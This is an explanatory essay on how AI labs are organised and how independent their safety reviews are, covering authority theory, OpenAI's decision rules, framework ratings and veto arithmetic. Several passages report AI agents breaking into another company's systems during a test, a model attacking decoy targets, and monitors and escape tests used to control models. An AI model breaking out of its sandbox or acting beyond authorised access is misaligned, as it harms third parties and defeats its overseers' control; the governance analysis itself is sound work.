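# Organisational structure of AI labs and the independence of safety review

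## How AI labs are organised, and what makes a safety review independent

An AI lab is a company that researches, trains and sells large AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, while Google DeepMind is part of a much bigger one. A lab's organisational structure determines who reports to whom, who works with whom and who can make which decisions. A researcher with a new idea may need approval from one person or from a whole chain of managers. The people who judge whether a model is safe may or may not work for the executive who wants to launch it.

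### From research idea to release

A model starts as a proposal from a research scientist who thinks a change to the training method will help. The scientist works with engineers to test it on small models, and the engineers write the code that spreads the work over many chips. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call this the planning phase. Developers run preliminary experiments and decide how much computing power the final run will get, while executives find the money and the chips. Campos and colleagues want most of the safety work done in this phase, because strong protections against theft or escape take a long time to build and nobody is yet pressing to meet a release date. Developers can use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, to predict how capability will grow with computing power, but they still have to measure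 the real model as it trains.

The final training run is the expensive part of developing a model. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) for its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During such a run, engineers keep it going, security staff protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and safety researchers work on how the model behaves. Campos and colleagues want tests repeated throughout the run because a model could slip out of its developers' control while still in training, whereas an aircraft endangers nobody until it flies.

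In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened the isolation, network controls and monitoring around its training machines. It then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls. Some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) for future versions of Astra stayed paused for longer, and OpenAI restarted a big one on 28 August.

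A lab's own staff usually start using a new model before its release, often to work on the lab's code. Security staff decide what the model is allowed to access, and safety researchers build monitors that check its reasoning and actions. OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model as capable as Astra could cause serious cyber harm: malicious people could misuse it, or the model could take actions nobody authorised. Unauthorised actions can happen as easily inside the company as outside it. Two weeks before drawing this distinction, OpenAI had written about strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

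Safety reviewers then judge what the model can do and whether the protections are good enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it got past the defences of both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level in its safety framework, the lab's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

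Product managers plan who gets the model, when and on what terms. Executives approve the launch, and the board of directors oversees the executives and can replace them. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after announcing the Critical finding. By then OpenAI had already decided how large a model to train, how to isolate it and when staff could start using it, so a reviewer brought in only for the launch would have missed those decisions.

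### Layers, and who really decides

A company's structure is flat when few layers of management separate the top from the people doing the work, and teams make many decisions themselves. It is hierarchical when decisions go up through several layers for approval. If *n* people do the front-line work and *s* people report to each manager, the company needs about log *n* / log *s* layers of managers.

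A hypothetical lab with 1,296 researchers and engineers would need 259 managers in four layers if each manager had six reports: 216 team leads, 36 managers above them, six directors and a chief executive. With 36 reports per manager, it would need only 36 managers and a chief executive, in two layers. The flatter structure would cost less to run, and an engineer with a concern would be two steps from the top instead of four. But managers would have less time for each person. A manager who spent an entire forty-hour week on their reports could give each of them more than six hours with six reports, but only 67 minutes with 36.

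That shortage of time strongly affects who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start, and each can put effort into learning them. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project that suits her best. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some projects are very bad and she could pick one of those if she chose blindly. She can still overrule him, but has no reason to. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

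Suppose the organisation chart gives an executive the final decision on every launch, but the executive fully understands only one proposal in five. The development team (the people who train the model or build products on it, and who are responsible for progress) understands nine in ten of its own proposals. Then the executive's judgement settles 20% of cases and the team's settles 72%. In the other 8%, nobody knows enough to decide and the proposal does not go ahead.

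Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including a large number of reports per manager, urgency, and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. They also point out that company directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, much as outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is complete usually have to pass it. Similarly, a board that first hears of a model in launch week usually has to approve the launch.

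Subordinates with real authority show more initiative, and a boss who accepts their proposals unread does well as long as their interests mostly match hers. But safety failures may harm third parties, and the model counts only what the boss and the subordinate gain. A project that benefits both of them and endangers strangers is therefore approved no matter which of them holds authority.

### Safety research is not safety review

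Safety research develops ways to train a model to stay within its instructions, to understand what happens inside it, or to test it. Safety review examines a particular model, training run or release for risk before it may go ahead. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often do both.

One of Astra's tests shows the difference between research and safety review. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong in the summer and set decoy targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Designing such a test is research, but deciding whether a clean result in a simulated environment is enough to justify releasing a model is review, and research skill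 does not give anyone the standing to make that decision.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams at AI companies rarely see risk management as their responsibility, and he advised against giving them the job of overseeing it. A lab can therefore publish well-regarded safety research without employing anyone whose job is to object to a launch. It can also have strict reviewers with poor tests, who will miss any danger that nobody has worked out how to measure.

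### Five tests of independence

A reviewer is independent when her reporting line, pay, information and job security do not depend on the team whose work she reviews. Labs can call a review independent on much thinner grounds than that, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

1. Whom does the reviewer report to?
2. Who sets the reviewer's pay and budget?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. Can the reviewer stop anything?
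5. Who can dismiss the reviewer?

Four of these have a basis in the rules of internal auditors, who check a company's controls from inside it. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of audit answers directly to the board, which approves the audit budget and authorises the head's appointment and removal. Auditors get unrestricted access to the data, records, staff and premises they need. The rule on pay is weaker, since the board only gives senior management "input", which leaves management some influence over the salary of the person who checks its work. Banks protect their chief risk officers in a similar way. Under *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, the board or its risk committee should approve any dismissal.

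An advisory safety review ends in a recommendation that someone else may overrule. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, internal use of a model or a release without anyone else's agreement.

Petra is an invented reviewer at an invented lab. She leads a team of six that examines every model before release.

| Question | Petra's situation | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The general counsel, who has no part in building models | Yes |
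| Pay and budget | The head of research sets her bonus, and her team's computing time comes out of the research allotment | No |
| Information | Every log, test result and version of the model, without asking | Yes |
| Stopping | She recommends and the chief executive decides | No |
| Dismissal | Only a committee of the board can remove her | Yes |

Even with three out of five, Petra may be unable to delay a launch. Suppose that ten days before one, her team sees something odd in the logs and wants to repeat a test on a larger scale. Petra may read anything she likes, but the head of research controls the chips she needs and wants them for the launch, so her pass on information means less than it seemed to. She writes that the release should wait. Nobody can fire her for it, though her bonus may shrink. The chief executive has one day to read her memo and has been hearing from the head of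 research for months. He is in the position of the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, and he goes ahead with the launch.

Counting how many tests of independence a reviewer passes is therefore a poor way to score them, because failing one test can undo a pass on another. If Petra had stop authority but the head of research could dismiss her, she might be dismissed after using it once. If she had her own budget but no stop authority, she could at least include the result of the larger test in her memo, which might be enough to change the decision.

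Giving reviewers more power does not always improve a safety review. A reviewer can approve an unsafe model or run (a false approval) or stop a safe one (a false stop). A reviewer who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for launches has good reason to stop too many models and runs.

### The three lines model

Large companies commonly arrange these roles by the three lines model. People in the first line run the business and manage its risks. The second line supplies expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that checks the other two and reports to the board, not to management. The idea probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA first called it the Three Lines of Defense, then reissued it as the Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020).

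Schuett describes how an AI company could divide responsibility for managing risk among three lines. In a smaller lab, the first line runs from the research lead in charge of a project, through the managers of broader research areas, to a chief technology or chief scientific officer. He prefers that one executive hold the top responsibility, because two might each leave it to the other. The second line consists of a risk team and the legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. The third line is an audit team that reports to a committee of the board. When the lab trains a model, the research lead has to manage its risks, and the risk team checks whether the tests were adequate. An auditor later examines whether the risk team really makes such checks or just signs the form, and tells the board.

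Petra belongs in the second line. Rule-makers disagree about how independent second-line staff can be. The IIA treats them as part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the international body of banking supervisors, lists both risk management and audit among the functions whose responsibility is independent from management. It also has the board approve the choice of their heads.

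Stop authority fits awkwardly with the other four tests. Halting a launch is a management decision, and the IIA protects auditors' independence by keeping them out of management decisions, so an auditor who passes the other four tests will still fail this one. Campos and colleagues also want a chief risk officer who challenges decisions but does not make them. They rely instead on a rule that if protections fall short of the level fixed in advance for a given capability, development must stop until they reach it. The rule works for dangers that were foreseen when it was written, provided that the measurements are honest.

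Schuett collects several objections to the model. Critics point out that the first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may be so close to the first that it adopts the same attitudes, or it may lack the skill to challenge the first line or see only what the first line chooses to show. Because several groups are responsible for risk, each may also rely on the others to manage it. Schuett thinks organisations should respond by setting the model up carefully rather than dropping it, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is better evidence that the model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

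### What the evidence has to answer

A tidy organisation chart proves little, as Petra's case suggests. Three questions need evidence.

In a flat organisation, warnings pass through fewer layers of management where they could get lost. Campos and colleagues describe how managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news up and hold bad news back, until the leadership sees only a small part of what it needs to know. But a flat structure can also leave a manager with 36 direct reports and no time to understand any of them. Whether flatness helps or harms could also differ between the quality of the technical work and its safety.

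Direct exchange between engineers and researchers seems likely to improve results, since each knows things the other needs, but people who talk all day may also come to share the same blind spots. A reviewer who joins these conversations may learn more about the model but become less willing to object to it.

Whether safety reviewers need the authority to stop work, or only to advise on it, depends on how often decision-makers overrule sound advice and how often reviewers would stop harmless work. Counting only accidents favours giving reviewers that authority, so the evidence should also include cases where reviewers stopped harmless work.

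## Who decides on training and release: the labs' own rules and the law

AI labs have put some of their decision rights in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto at most of the companies. OpenAI's process is easier to follow because it has published a page on who recommends, decides and may reverse a decision.

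### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it could help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

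Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, the group can recommend a deeper investigation. When a model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the protections, or recommend stronger protections or different release terms.

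The recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so its members cannot delay a launch by declining to give an opinion.

The group does badly on the tests of independence. It reports to the executive who decides on the launch. Leadership appoints its members and chair and decides whether to reappoint them after their one-year terms, so a member who objected to several launches could lose her seat within a year without being dismissed. OpenAI has published no rule on members' pay. The group does better on information, since it reviews all the relevant material, but OpenAI does not specify which team writes the two reports. The group has no stop authority, and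 OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The case for this arrangement is that one person clearly owns the decision, and a cautious committee cannot block a harmless model indefinitely. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored a clear warning would therefore risk the staff finding out.

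As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the group may also have more influence than its advisory role suggests. If a chief executive forms his own view on one recommendation in five and disagrees with a quarter of those, he departs from the group's advice in only 5% of cases. Those cases are unlikely to be random, however, because he will study the biggest launches most closely, where the company has the most to lose from a delay.

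When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the group does more than advise and makes the final decision. It also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI designs its tests around them, so a danger missing from the threat models may never appear in a report.

Nothing in the framework stops Leadership from reorganising the staff who run the tests. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

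### What OpenAI's board may do

The chief executive answers to the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework OpenAI issued about ten weeks later does not mention this power on its page about decision-making, where the committee's role is to review decisions and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may not have meant to reduce the committee's powers, but delaying and reversing a release would work very differently in the week of a launch. The committee could delay a release just by saying it still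 had questions, whereas the board would have to be confident enough to overrule the chief executive, and if it acted after the launch, it could not undo what people had already done with the model.

The committee also has to know about a decision before it can review it. It may require reports from Leadership, but OpenAI's published rules do not oblige Leadership to tell the committee when Leadership has overruled the Safety Advisory Group. If Leadership does not say so, a director would have to ask or hear about it from someone else.

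### Release, internal use and training

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers some systems used only inside the company, such as an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) that is substantially more capable than earlier systems. A major change to an existing model's terms of use, such as letting customers train it further, can require a new review.

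The rules cover training less thoroughly than release. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it picks a point during development at which to apply its framework. A model rated High needs protection against theft during development, but most other protections only have to be ready by release. For models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

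In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it judged Astra to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. The announcement discussed the safeguards such a model requires and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI therefore determines how strict its promise is by choosing which safeguards to specify, and Leadership makes the final decision on those as well.

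In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for emergencies during training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

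This is the closest thing to stop authority in OpenAI's published rules, and it reverses the burden of proof. An engineer who is unsure about an alert is supposed to stop the run, whereas a member of the Safety Advisory Group who is unsure about a release has to persuade Leadership to wait. However, the power covers only an apparent breach in progress, so nobody can use it to halt a run because the model is becoming too capable. The research team, which wants the run to continue, also helps judge whether the alert is real. Leadership also has to keep paying for the monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

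The table sets out these decision rights under the 2025 framework and the monitoring rules of August 2026.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who reviews | Who decides | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the framework applies in an unclear case | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Release of a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| Internal use | Safety Advisory Group, for agents well beyond earlier systems | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
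| Training | Safety Advisory Group, at a chosen point if OpenAI expects severe risk before release | Chief executive or delegate | Board |
| Whether to continue after a top-priority alert | Safety, security and research teams | The same teams, who should pause unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes | Not specified |
| Changes to the framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board |

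### The promised rewrite

OpenAI has accepted that the 2025 framework is out of date. After its agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Constantin added that most of the framework dated from December 2023. That may understate how much changed in the 2025 version, for which OpenAI listed twelve sets of changes.

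OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* covers guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September, while it was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. They include an alert that automatically pauses the affected run and calls a person on duty. This puts a worried engineer in an easier position than the August rules did, because the decision is now whether to restart a paused run rather than whether to interrupt colleagues' expensive work.

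OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A model that is only slightly better than the last one would therefore need a review before staff start using it for practical work, which the 2025 framework did not clearly require.

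It is less clear who carries out the new reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment in scope. The word "may" could be loose drafting, or it could mean that other staff do most of the reviews and the group sees only some. In that case, the independence of those staff would matter more than the group's.

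### What California and the European Union require

Labs no longer write these documents entirely by choice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's law SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing risk, including the risk from models they use internally. In the European Union, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and the Code's Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for managing the risks.

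OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both sets of rules. It sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, and its definition includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It applies to OpenAI's released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

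OpenAI mostly assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Code. The directors of the Irish company oversee these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment, and under that framework the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI does not explain whether the Irish directors could keep a model off the European market after the chief executive had approved it, or which staff would advise them. If the directors had no staff of their own, they would have to rely on the people whose decision they were checking.

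More people are involved in changing this document than in deciding on a release. The Safety Advisory Group may propose an update, as may the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executives. OpenAI's lawyers run the process. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board receive material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update, so outsiders can at least see when it has loosened a rule.

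California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, about half a million times the maximum fine for one violation.

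Fining a lab for breaking its own promises could also encourage it to promise less. A lab that writes "the safety committee must approve every release" violates its framework the first time an executive skips the committee, so it has a reason to write "we may consult the safety committee where appropriate" instead, which makes a violation much harder to prove. The duty to publish encourages labs to promise more, because journalists, customers and staff can compare different labs' frameworks.

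### How twelve frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made that comparison systematically. They turned the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, into 65 weighted criteria. They then made 780 judgements, one for each company on each criterion, and each included a score, quotations of the relevant passages, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

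Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so no company came close to using all the good practices already found in the industry.

The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 75%. This was the widest gap in the study. For risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that labs can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk have yet to be developed. If so, labs could fix much of their governance without waiting for new research.

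Scores were especially low for independent oversight. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive risk officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it properly, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal audit.

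Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies assess their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

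These conditions may not prevent a general decline in safeguards. Suppose three labs each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Each of the three could drop to 60% and still truthfully claim to be more careful than the fourth. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but a lab could argue that anyone with bad intentions would use the fourth lab's model instead. OpenAI's Leadership, which is also under pressure to keep up with competitors, makes that judgement with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

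The ratings have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues list. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. A lab could score 75% for describing a risk officer's post well even if it ignores the officer, and would score zero if it had a powerful risk officer but never mentioned the post in its framework. They also graded the presence of commitments more than their quality, and the scores involve subjective judgement. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the benchmark and the rating, so a company that manages risk well but differently from the benchmark might get little credit.

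On its own, the overall score is also a weak measure of independence. The published averages are consistent with governance making up a quarter of the total, in which case a lab with no independent oversight could in principle still score 75%. The rating dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's document for California and the EU.

### A named owner, a date, a number and a tested stop

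Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a harder test for a lab's answer to the question of who can say no. They distinguish technical control, meaning that someone could in fact stop an AI system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. An answer counts only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title is not enough;
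- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect;
- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

OpenAI's rules for releases pass only part of this test. The framework is dated 15 April 2025, but the owner is "the CEO or a person designated by them". The chief executive is publicly known, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the delegate's name when someone else makes the decision.

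OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for each major deployment, but not the kind of number Rosenbacke and colleagues want, such as how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release or how often Leadership overruled it. OpenAI could probably produce these figures easily, since it already promises to document the group's decisions. Outsiders could then tell whether the group has real authority or is only consulted. If Leadership had followed the group every time, including on large launches that the group wanted to delay, the lack of a formal veto would matter much less.

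The board's power to stop work is harder to judge. By November 2026 OpenAI had paused some training and held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. Such pauses show that a company can stop its own work, but not that the board could stop it against the chief executive's wishes. Nobody can assume the board has that power until someone has tried to use it.

The August monitoring rule is better than the framework because it has a date and a time limit that an outsider could check, and it requires the run to be paused if a breach can't be ruled out within 30 minutes. But three teams share the decision, with no named owner, and OpenAI's description of the rule doesn't include a test under independent observation. In such a test, an observer could set off a realistic alert without warning the teams and time how long they took to pause the run.

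OpenAI tests its technical control by having its strongest models try to escape from their isolated environments. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Engineers need a working way to stop a run, but they also need to know whether they are allowed to use it in the middle of the night on a run their director cares about.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to start by keeping a record of each important decision. The lab would write down beforehand who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it, then add the outcome later. The record would include earlier choices that make a release hard to refuse, such as which tests the lab ran and which incidents it treated as minor. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The public would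 see a summary naming the person responsible for the decision, but the challenger's name would stay with a supervisor so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

Naming the owner could make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such an owner to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They want any later review to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time. That is difficult after a disaster, when the warnings look much clearer, and an executive who expects an unfair review will hold back some safe models.

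The evidence behind the proposal is also limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is a reason to think one lab could start alone. But people mostly remember the mechanisms that lasted, and a fair test would also have to include rules that one party adopted and later dropped when its competitors did not follow.

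## What theory predicts about layers, vetoes and second opinions

At OpenAI, a committee advises on a release and one executive decides. A lab could instead require two people to approve each release, or let either one approve it alone. Economists have compared such arrangements since the 1980s, using formulas that show the benefits and drawbacks of adding a veto.

### Two reviewers, two kinds of mistake

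*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986) compares two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower office examines every project and forwards the ones it likes to a higher office, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, two firms examine projects separately, and a project that one turns down can still go to the other. Sah and Stiglitz were mainly thinking of bureaucratic and market economies, but wrote that the analysis also applies inside large companies.

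Suppose two reviewers each approve a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other. If both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If one approval is enough, it goes ahead with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*), because a project that the first reviewer rejects gets another chance.

If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability *p*, accepting either approval instead of requiring both raises the project's chance of passing by 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is positive unless the reviewers always approve or always reject. Requiring both approvals therefore lets through fewer projects, good and bad, which reduces false approvals but increases false stops. The two rules would give the same results if reviewers never made mistakes.

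The number of vetoes in a lab can differ from the number of management layers. A lab with five layers has only one reviewer if four of those layers just pass the paperwork along, and a flat lab can still require two signatures.

### What a second veto costs

Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 proposed releases, 10 of which are unsafe. Each reviewer passes a safe release with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2.

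| Who must approve | Safe releases passed, of 90 | Unsafe releases passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 2 |
| Both of two | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| Either of two | 89.1 | 3.6 |
| All of three | 65.6 | 0.08 |
| Any two of three | 87.5 | 1.04 |

Adding a second reviewer with a veto stops 8.1 more safe releases and 1.6 more unsafe ones. The second veto is therefore worthwhile if approving an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as stopping a safe one (8.1 / 1.6).

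If a false approval does less harm than that, the lab should use the second reviewer for appeals, which would let through 8.1 more safe releases and 1.6 more unsafe ones. Unless reviewers' time is expensive, a lone reviewer is never the best choice. Sah and Stiglitz explain this by looking at the releases on which the two reviewers disagree. In the example there are 19.4 of these, and 3.2 of them are unsafe. The lab should approve all such releases if they are worth making on average, and reject them all if they are not.

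The break-even figure depends heavily on what share of proposals are dangerous. If only one release in 100 were unsafe, the second veto would stop about 56 safe releases for each unsafe one it caught. That might still be worthwhile for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but not for a small update to a chatbot. A lab could sensibly require two approvals for its most capable models and one for everything else.

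Each further veto brings a smaller benefit. A third veto stops 7.3 more safe releases to catch 0.32 more unsafe ones, or about 23 false stops for each false approval it prevents. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out the best number of reviewers, and the best level of agreement to require in a committee, when reviews cost money.

Requiring two votes out of three produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a lone reviewer, which no arrangement of two reviewers can do. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* likewise concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. But a majority vote passes more than twice as many unsafe releases as two reviewers who can each veto a release, so a lab that fears a catastrophe may prefer the vetoes.

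### Deference and advice do the same damage

Suppose Petra, the invented reviewer, examines each release first and her colleague Omar examines it second. Both must approve, but Omar is busy and copies Petra's answer half the time, so only half the releases get a second real review. On average, 76.95 safe releases and 1.2 unsafe ones pass. Omar's veto stops half as many unsafe releases as it would if he reviewed every release himself, and it also blocks half as many safe ones.

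Suppose that Omar always makes up his own mind but can only advise, and the chief executive overrules half his objections at random. Petra passes 81 safe releases. Omar objects to 8.1 of them and the chief executive lets 4.05 of those through, so 76.95 safe releases again go ahead. Petra also passes two unsafe releases. Omar objects to 1.6 of them and the chief executive lets 0.8 of those through, so 1.2 unsafe releases again go ahead.

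Deference and mere advice therefore weaken the review equally, but they leave different records. If Omar copies Petra, nobody ever has to overrule him, so he would look perfect if the lab published only how often executives overruled reviewers. The lab would also need to publish how often each reviewer objected.

Real executives don't overrule people at random. If the chief executive knew enough to overrule 70% of Omar's mistaken objections and only 30% of his sound ones, 78.6 safe releases and 0.88 unsafe ones would pass. Advice would then be better than a veto unless a false approval did more than about 12 times as much harm as a false stop. But the most valuable models may also be the most dangerous, and an executive keen to ship them might overrule 30% of the mistaken objections and 70% of the sound ones. Then 75.3 safe releases and 1.52 unsafe ones would pass, which is worse on both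 counts than overruling at random. How well OpenAI's advisory group works also depends on which objections the chief executive overrules.

### NASA and the Challenger launch

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, which reformers tended to see as waste, protects against the failure of any one part. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work to both kinds of mistake and applied the theory to NASA before and after January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven.

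For NASA, a false approval means launching an unsafe shuttle, and a false stop means delaying one that would have flown safely. Adding an official who can say no reduces false approvals, while adding a spare official who can say yes reduces false stops. Either could be called a "backup", so the term doesn't specify which mistake the extra person is supposed to prevent. Heimann later also tested his theory on the US Food and Drug Administration, including its handling of new AIDS therapies, because a drug regulator can harm patients both by approving a bad drug and by holding back a good one.

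Several approvals provide little more protection than one if they all rely on the same report from below. NASA required several levels of management to certify that a shuttle was ready. If those levels had judged independently, false approvals should have been very rare. But the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching because of the cold. Their managers reversed the advice under pressure from NASA, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about it.

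### What the formulas leave out

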